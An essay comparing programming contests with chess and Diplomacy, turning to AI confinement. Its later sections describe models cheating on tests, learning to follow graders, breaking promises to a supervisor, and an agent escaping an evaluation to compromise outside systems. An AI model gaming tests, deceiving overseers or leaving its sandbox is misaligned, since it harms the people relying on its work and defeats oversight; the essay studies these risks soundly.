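Contests share the two features of chess that helped AlphaZero most, a complete objective and a verdict that takes little computation. These features are why reinforcement learning works so well on both. Contest verdicts are less reliable, though, because a judge sometimes accepts a wrong program, while the rules of chess never award a win to the wrong player.

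Contests also lack an opponent. The Codeforces post *AI might erase CP, but not us* points out that contestants solve problems independently, apart from hacks. The lack of an opponent makes training harder. In self-play, the opponent improves as fast as the player, so AlphaZero never ran out of suitable games. Contest problems don't get harder by themselves, and somebody has to invent each one. AlphaCode had only about 13,000 to train on, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games.

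The analogy fails more seriously for inputs and outputs. AlphaZero received positions in a numerical encoding that people had designed, but a contestant receives text. The longest-run problem might appear as a story about a courier who loads parcels in order and must not exceed the van's weight limit. The contestant has to recognise the list, the bound and the run in it. This takes ordinary reading ability, which a programmer also needs to understand an issue or a manual.

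Contest answers are also written in a general-purpose language. C++ can express the two-marker program, a web browser or a computer virus, whereas AlphaZero's 4,672 moves can express only chess. Only the judge's restrictions limit what a contest submission can do.

A lot of software also contains solved contest problems. For example, the invoicing firm could use two markers to limit each customer to 20 exports an hour. For each new request, the program would move the right marker forward to include it, move the left marker past any requests more than an hour old, and refuse the new request if more than 20 remained between the markers. Chess resembles strategy in some ways, but nobody's strategy contains a game of chess, and a chess opening has no comparable use in a military campaign.

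This also affects what happens when machines get better than people. Pal (2026) observes in *Deep Blue* that chess players still make their names by beating other people, while developers can't take the same comfort because most people see software as a utility. For example, a customer who wants a working export feature doesn't care whether a person wrote it.

Contests are much closer to software engineering than chess is to strategy. In experiments with language models, contest skill carried over only partly to work on repositories, but a chess network's skill would carry over to strategy even less.

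### Simon's doubts about chess

Chess may be a less tidy problem than this comparison assumes. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Simon calls a problem well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of six conditions, which in shortened form are:

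1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. Some representation of the problem covers the start, the goal and every state the solver may reach or consider.
3. The representation also covers every move, including illegal ones that the solver might think about.
4. It can hold any knowledge about the problem that the solver acquires.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
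6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

Chess seems to meet all the criteria for a well-structured problem. But Simon objects that "best move" has a definite meaning only in principle. In practice a program has to maximise an approximate score, and the move with the highest score may not win. The opponent's replies also differ from the ones the program predicted, and the program can't take back its own moves. Simon therefore regards chess as well structured "in the small", when the player is considering one move, but ill structured over a whole game.

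AlphaZero weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because its v is still an estimate. That estimate is far better than any program had in 1973, and Simon says that how well structured a problem is depends on the power of the solver. His doubts also concern the player's difficulty in choosing moves. Anyone who knows the rules can see who won, so a task can be closed and still look ill structured to whoever has to solve it.

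Hard contest problems require the solver to bring in a new way of seeing the problem halfway through, which Simon's fourth condition rules out. For the reservoir problem at the 2025 ICPC finals, for example, Gemini had to introduce the priority values itself.

Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is an architect designing a house. The client gives a budget and a number of rooms, but at first there is no definite test for a good design. The architect divides the house into parts, such as the structure and the heating, and recalls the requirements for each part when they become relevant. Designing a heating system that must keep the house at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside is a fairly well-structured problem. Solutions to separate parts can conflict, however. Simon quotes an account of battleship design in which about fourteen departments each worked on their own part, then had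 to settle at round-table meetings which requirements to sacrifice. The slow export has the same difficulty on a small scale, since the single large query solves a well-structured part of the problem but may overload the server.

Simon concludes that AI needs no fundamentally new mechanism for ill-structured problems, and that the size of the relevant knowledge may be the only thing that distinguishes them from well-structured ones. The record since then mostly supports him, because the same language models now do well at both contests and repository tasks. Much of what whoever is fixing the export lacks is knowledge that someone could look up. But no log records how many extra seconds the firm should accept to save a gigabyte of memory. Simon jokes that the more distinguished the architect, the fewer constraints anyone expects from the client. A programmer or an AI system doesn't always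 have permission to supply the missing constraints.

Simon also addresses the objection that the real problem solving is over once somebody has given a problem its structure. He replies that if this were true, only the first of several similar tasks would be a problem. Contests are good evidence for his reply, since the organisers supply all the structure and most contestants still can't solve the hardest problems.

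### Chess lessons and contest winners

Psychologists have tested whether playing chess makes people better at other things. They distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of cognitive ability. But this could be because people with high ability take up chess and stay with it.

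Experiments with schoolchildren can separate these explanations. Sala and Gobet combined the results and found that chess lessons raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy. *Your move* reports that the analysis covered 24 studies, with 2,788 pupils who learned chess and 2,433 who did not, and presents it as evidence that chess skills transfer. Sala and Gobet disagree, because nearly all the studies compared chess with ordinary lessons, and pupils may do better just because they have an exciting new activity and an enthusiastic teacher. An active control group, which gets a different new activity, addresses this problem. Only one of the chess studies had such a group, and its effect was 0.10. In research on music lessons, where active control groups are more common, the effect fell from 0.25 to 0.03.

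The two researchers then ran the missing experiment, reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). In it, 233 Italian pupils had chess lessons, draughts lessons or only their usual classes. The groups' adjusted averages on a six-question mathematics test were 1.64, 1.75 and 1.83 respectively, with no significant difference. A smaller experiment with Go in place of draughts found no clear benefit from chess either. The paper also cites an English trial by another team, in which 1,965 children learned chess and 1,900 did not. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups did equally well in public examinations.

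In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) reported an estimated effect of 0.01 for chess against active control groups. The estimate comes from only three samples, but results for music, video games and memory training are also close to zero. *Benefits of Playing at School* found that modern board games improved pupils' scores on some mathematics and memory tests, but its control group had only regular classes.

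An old explanation for these results is that skill transfers between two activities to the extent that they share elements. Chess experts rely on tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, which don't occur in arithmetic. Contests and software jobs have far more in common, including the programming language, the standard algorithms and the habit of testing edge cases. The theory therefore predicts that contests will help with those parts of the job but do little for talking to customers. Results from children with 25 hours of lessons are only a rough guide to how skill transfers in experts, though, and a poor guide to how it transfers in AI.

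The best-known evidence on how contest winners perform at work is a remark by Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. Google had used machine learning to find which features of its employees predicted good performance. Norvig said in a talk that winning programming contests "was actually a negative factor for performing well on the job" (quoted in *Berksons paradox*, 2015). According to the blog post *programming competitions work performance*, Norvig explained that contest winners are used to producing solutions fast, while people who go slowly and make sure things are right do better at work.

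*Berksons paradox* offers a statistical explanation instead. Suppose a university scores applicants from 0 to 100 on contests and on job skills, and accepts anyone whose total is at least 150. Someone who scores 95 on contests needs only 55 on job skills, but someone who scores 60 needs 90. If the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread among applicants, they have a correlation of −0.5 among those accepted.

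In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017) thinks something like this happened at Google, which gave contest results too much weight when hiring in the early 2000s. Furrow got an internship there after one phone interview, with a physics degree, no experience and a good contest result. The study also gave the winner of a major contest the same label as someone who had lost a weak regional. Furrow used to lead engineering for Google's contest, so he isn't neutral, but these criticisms are reasonable.

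Norvig later corrected the remark. The correlation had appeared in a small initial data set and went away when Google gathered more data, so all the explanations may have been for a coincidence. The correction doesn't show that contest skill is useless at work, because the data still covered only people Google had chosen to hire.

### Diplomacy and the people in a repository

Some board games do require players to deal with people. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate in private, making promises that aren't binding, then all reveal their moves at once. A player needs allies to make progress but has to outdo them to win.

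Self-play alone does not work well in a game with allies, because copies of a program may develop habits that suit one another but make no sense to people. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that nobody can beat on average. Researchers at Meta used self-play to train a program that was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several human players.

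Their next system, Cicero, learned from people as well. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). A language model trained on 40,408 human games with messages handled the conversation, while a planning program predicted what each player would do. The predictions balanced two assumptions, that people pursue their own advantage and that they behave as people usually do. In each step of the calculation, the probability of a move a was proportional to

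τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is how often people would make the move in that situation, given the conversation, Q(a) is its expected value to the player, and λ sets the weight on human habits.

Suppose people in a given position keep a promise 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.1 more than keeping the promise. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%, close to the human rate of 20%. It rises to 40% with λ at 0.1 and 65% with λ at 0.05. Chess needs no such term, because AlphaZero can model its opponent as looking for the best move.

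Cicero played 40 games in an online league without the other players knowing it was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. But Cicero was less skilled with people than these scores suggest. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen more games in which people also watched for AI players and lies. Cicero won nearly all of them, but the human players could reliably identify it, and it was less persuasive than they were.

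The team also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, some of which could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained about 0.2 of a territory, with a margin of error that includes zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero evidently won mainly through tactics. Its model of people could still matter, since the planning program used human habits to predict moves even when nobody was talking.

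General-purpose models can now play the full game too. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness that lets ordinary language models play without special training, and the larger models did best. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), however, found that language models initially used different tactics from people's, and that building rapport and giving reassurance were among the best predictors of success in human games.

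The repository tasks most like Diplomacy are those whose outcome depends on what other people decide to do. For example, maintainers who want to remove an old setting have to guess which other projects rely on it, whether those projects will adapt in time, and how much warning will keep them cooperative. Other examples are a change that needs two teams to release new versions on the same day and a working pull request that a maintainer doesn't yet want. The Bun port was much more like chess because it had the old program as its reference.

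Cicero's history also suggests that coding agents trained mainly on one another's reviews might settle on conventions that suit them but that human maintainers find hard to follow. Meta addressed the similar problem in Cicero by penalising play that strayed too far from human behaviour. Rewarding agents for following a project's existing style would do something similar for code.

Cicero planned its messages around the current turn's moves and did not consider how they would affect its relations with other players later in the game. This did little harm in a league of two-hour games with hidden usernames. It would be a bigger problem in a software repository, where a programmer who talks a maintainer into accepting a bad change will probably need the same maintainer's approval again later.

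## What a closed task confines

A winning contest system searches an enormous space of possible programs for one that will get a particular result. Researchers who study AI risk call this outcome-steering, or consequentialist planning, which means choosing actions because of their predicted results. It worries them because a system that is good enough at it, and has the wrong goal, may find ways around the people trying to stop it. They would have less to worry about if outcome-steering could be strong in one domain and absent elsewhere. Contests seem to offer an example, and the argument runs as follows:

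1. The best contest systems are extremely good at outcome-steering.
2. The only outcome they steer towards is the judge's verdict, and the task ends there.
3. Modelling the world outside the problem earns nothing, so contest training gives a system no reason to learn to plan in that world.

If this is right, developers could get superhuman work from a system that has no ability to scheme against anyone.

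AlphaCode fits most of this description. It could only write programs, and only the verdict on them counted. But it is a poor example of strong outcome-steering, because it was only about as good as a typical entrant. Its network had mostly learned to imitate human programmers, and people had designed the search.

OpenAI's system at the 2026 AtCoder finals was certainly strong enough, but the third premise is a problem. The system used a general-purpose model that had learned things like how email works long before the contest, even though that knowledge earned it no points there. A small harness with no internet access limited the model to the contest problems. With a different harness, the same model could have started work on the slow export.

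### Closed tasks and closed systems

A closed task is therefore different from a closed system, which cannot act outside its task because it lacks either the ability or the access.

| System | Task | What keeps it from acting elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero at chess | Closed | Ability: it can only output chess moves |
| AlphaCode | Closed | Mostly ability: it can only write programs, which the judge runs under restrictions |
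| OpenAI's 2026 AtCoder entry | Closed | Access: the harness has no internet connection |
| The agents that ported Bun | Mostly open | Access: the permissions and reviews that the team sets up |

Limits on a system's abilities hold wherever it runs. A copy of AlphaZero on an open network still plays only chess. Limits on access last only while someone maintains them and the system does not get around them.

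A task that looks closed can still have effects outside its evaluation. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. The designers had assumed that the task would have no outside effects, and OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual restrictions to see what its models could do. The test was about breaking into systems, so leaving it took the same skills OpenAI was measuring. A programming problem about the longest run in a list gives a model much less reason to try anything similar.

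### Drexler's bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues in detail that very capable AI can consist of bounded parts. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from what AI developers do, which is build systems that perform tasks, or "services". Earlier work had usually imagined advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

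Such a collection of services could still be general, even if no single service were a general agent. Building a new AI system is a task, so some services could build others as needed. Drexler's slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) equate this automated development of services with general intelligence.

Drexler also argues that strong optimisation is a strong constraint, because optimising a system for a bounded task puts pressure on it to drop whatever doesn't help with that task. AlphaZero's training, for example, made it better at chess and at nothing else. This complicates the common assumption that a system gets more dangerous the harder developers optimise it.

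This doesn't describe a general model that enters a contest, but Drexler also argues that a system can know a great deal about the world and still have a narrow task. A translation service, for instance, benefits from extensive knowledge of the things people write about, and Drexler thinks it could be superintelligent and safe. On this view, a model's confinement depends more on what it is working towards than on what it knows, so knowing how email works did not make OpenAI's contest model less confined.

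In the report, Drexler warns that human-like learning about the world brings its own risks, that systems driven by reinforcement learning remain potentially dangerous, and that services could help people build dangerous agents. He does not claim that services would make AI safe. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, writes in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that he found the ideas important but remained sceptical of many of the conclusions.

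### Yudkowsky and Ngo on theorem provers

In 2021 Ngo defended a kind of confinement himself, in a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that controlling advanced AI is extremely difficult. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts by observing that AI has solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less general systems than people had expected. In the debate he gave the example of an AI that learns only to prove mathematical theorems, perhaps with one part setting problems and another solving them. His intuition was that it could become far better than any human at this without having goals about the real world. A system that learned only from contest verdicts would closely resemble this theorem prover.

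Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was underestimating how much theorem proving has in common with other kinds of problem solving. He argued that people prove theorems with brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and dealing with other people, so the abilities they use can't be specific to mathematics. He said that, similarly, nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones at all, because the two skills are nearly the same.

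He did allow that an AI might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a huge number of shallow patterns, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He also thought that a fairly dim general AI trained only in fields like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

AlphaCode arguably relied on shallow patterns and wide search, and it reached only the middle of the field. AI reached the top only after models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the same models also improved at repository work. That is roughly what Yudkowsky would have expected. But contest and repository work have turned out to differ more than driving a red car and driving a blue one. Most of the models that learned to fix many more repository issues got no better at contest problems. If skill carries over so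 unevenly between two kinds of programming, it is hard to be confident that it would carry over from proving theorems to manipulating people.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do some reasoning although it had learned only from text. Ngo also said he would have been much more worried if developers had needed to train models on tasks in complex environments to achieve this. Models still learn from text first, but developers now also train them to work in repositories with tools, which is much closer to what Ngo had in mind.

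Yudkowsky's other reply was that every AI output affects the world, whatever its makers call the task. A contest entry's effects are tiny because nobody uses the program after the verdict. A solution to the longest-run problem is therefore harmless, however clever the search that found it. But if the invoicing firm copies a winning program into its export code, the program affects customers, and the firm needs to know more about it than that it passed. Developers who want useful work from a confined system will keep facing this problem, because the work is useful only when someone uses it outside the contest.

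### Narrow systems and what developers build

Developers have mostly entered general systems in contests, and even NVIDIA's contest model started from one. This makes economic sense because a general model can earn money from thousands of kinds of work, with contest skill as a small addition, while a company would have to fund a narrow contest system from contests alone, which bring in hardly any money. So even if a narrow system were enough to win contests, we could not infer much from that about the systems people will actually have.

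Drexler's best reply is that the services model describes how people develop and use AI, not what is inside it. OpenAI's AtCoder entry had seven hours and a fixed set of problems, and it had to deliver only programs. That is a bounded service, even though a general model provided it. In a later review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote that the abstract model fits today's reality quite well, although language models had diverged from anything the report anticipated.

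This seems fair to me as a description of contests, but it gives up a lot.

The boundary then lies in the arrangement around the model, and people have to maintain it every time they use the model. Drexler also argued that general agents would offer no compelling value. This looks doubtful as a forecast of demand, since a firm would pay for an agent that could take a complaint such as "export is slow for some users" and fix the problem. However, such a coding agent is still some way from the single, self-directed mind Drexler was arguing against.

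### Passing the tests and doing the job

Confinement also depends on the goal a system pursues within the task. A contest organiser wants a program that solves the problem, but the judge accepts any program that passes the tests. In a well-made contest, a program that does one almost always does the other, so the results don't show which goal a system is pursuing.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures whether models follow the problem statement or the tests when the two conflict, using coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. An impossible version of the longest-run problem might have a test that expects 4 for the list 4, 2, 1, 6, 1, 1 with S equal to 8, although the correct answer is 3. A program can pass that test only by violating the problem statement. Frontier models frequently cheated in this way, and stronger models generally cheated more.

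A model can also learn to cheat without being told to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with loopholes, including a misleading measure of success and a chance for the model to grade itself. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes just because doing so increased their reward.

It is less clear how far the habit spreads. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models that were trained on examples of cheating and then tested on 13 new kinds of loophole. When asked to look for loopholes, both found about 35%. Without that request, one model still exploited about 25%, while the other exploited fewer than 5%. The two had learned about the same ability but very different inclinations to use it. One suggestion in a discussion of *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* is that a model trained almost entirely on software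 tasks may learn to misbehave only in software, which would limit the misbehavior but not protect a firm that uses the model to write software.

### Models that follow the grader

A model might go further and learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This directly challenges the premise that modelling the outside world brings no reward, because every training task has a grader and modelling it can bring a great deal.

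The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. If the model follows users, its style should change with the users' supposed preference, and if it follows the grader, with the grader's. The measure is

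Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂,

where R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it, R₂ is how often it does so when the other party prefers it, and logit R is the natural logarithm of R / (1 − R). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

The team applied this to four stages of an o3 training run without safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little.

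In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. Late in training, it broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training (Δ = 4.2) and by about 2 early on (Δ = 0.7).

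Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating these models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than a few ways to cheat.

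This evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was uncertain on some of the tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get the documents to work, so the null result could mean a poor set-up, but it could equally mean that o3's training had some feature that Olmo's lacked. The o3 result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it usually does.

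A reward-seeker's interest might still end with the verdict, because the classic version, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, wants high reward only in the current episode. The article also warns that similar motivations are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model that wants to do well in later training would care about what happens after the verdict.

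### Why varied training may spread reward-seeking

The mathematics of natural selection helps to explain how a habit nobody asked for can spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use for evolution. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is the reward and w̄ is the average reward. In the earlier example of 100 attempts at the longest-run problem, 20 attempts counted steps first, 14 passed, and 10 did both. The covariance is 0.10 − 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.072, and dividing by 0.14 gives 0.51. Keeping only the successful attempts would therefore raise the share that count steps from 20% to 71%. Real training moves a small part of the way at each step.

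Counting steps helps solve the problem, but under the equation a trait can spread without helping. In a toy experiment in the paper, a trait with no influence on reward spread because it tended to accompany actions that earned reward. But a trait must appear before it can spread. AlphaZero's network could never start reasoning about its grader, whereas a language model has read about graders and can write about them, so training can reinforce such reasoning.

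Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a general framework for measuring such pressures. One of them may come from variety in the training tasks. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If 10,000 successful attempts all come from one kind of task, training can reinforce a trick specific to that task 10,000 times. If they are spread across 1,000 kinds of task, each task-specific trick gets only about ten chances, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 attempts.

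*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a toy model where enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. For each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking, variety must increase by a roughly constant factor to compensate. This is only a toy model, and the same reasoning also applies to good general habits, such as reading the requirements carefully and testing one's own code.

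If the hypothesis is right, it is a reason not to rely on general models for confined work. A system trained only on contests would face less pressure towards reward-seeking than a model trained on contests, repositories, office work and everything else its developer could grade. Developers build general models because they are more useful.

### What transfer would mean for confinement

If skill transferred strongly in both directions between competitive programming and software engineering, training a model to win contests would also make it a capable software engineer. The closed task would then confine very little, and safety would depend on limits on access and on the model's goals.

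If little skill transfers in either direction between contests and open-ended work, a system trained only on contests would remain weak at open-ended work however many contests it won, even if someone copied it out of its harness. The confinement argument depends on this. But such a system would also be little help with the slow export, beyond writing pieces that somebody else had specified, and developers who wanted more would train it on open tasks.

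One-way transfer between contests and repository work could be misleading. If contest practice improved repository work but not the reverse, a developer who trained a system only on contests to keep it safe would unintentionally give it wider abilities. If only repository practice carried over to contests, contest training would stay contained, but a contest win would not show whether the winning system was narrow or general.

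The published experiments are consistent with modest transfer from contests to repositories and very little in the other direction, though none is clean enough to settle the question. They also measure only ability, and a model could carry reward-seeking from contests into a repository even if its skill with algorithms was no use there. Researchers who train one copy of a model only on contests should check both whether it gets better at fixing repositories and whether it starts to prioritize passing tests over what the maintainers want.
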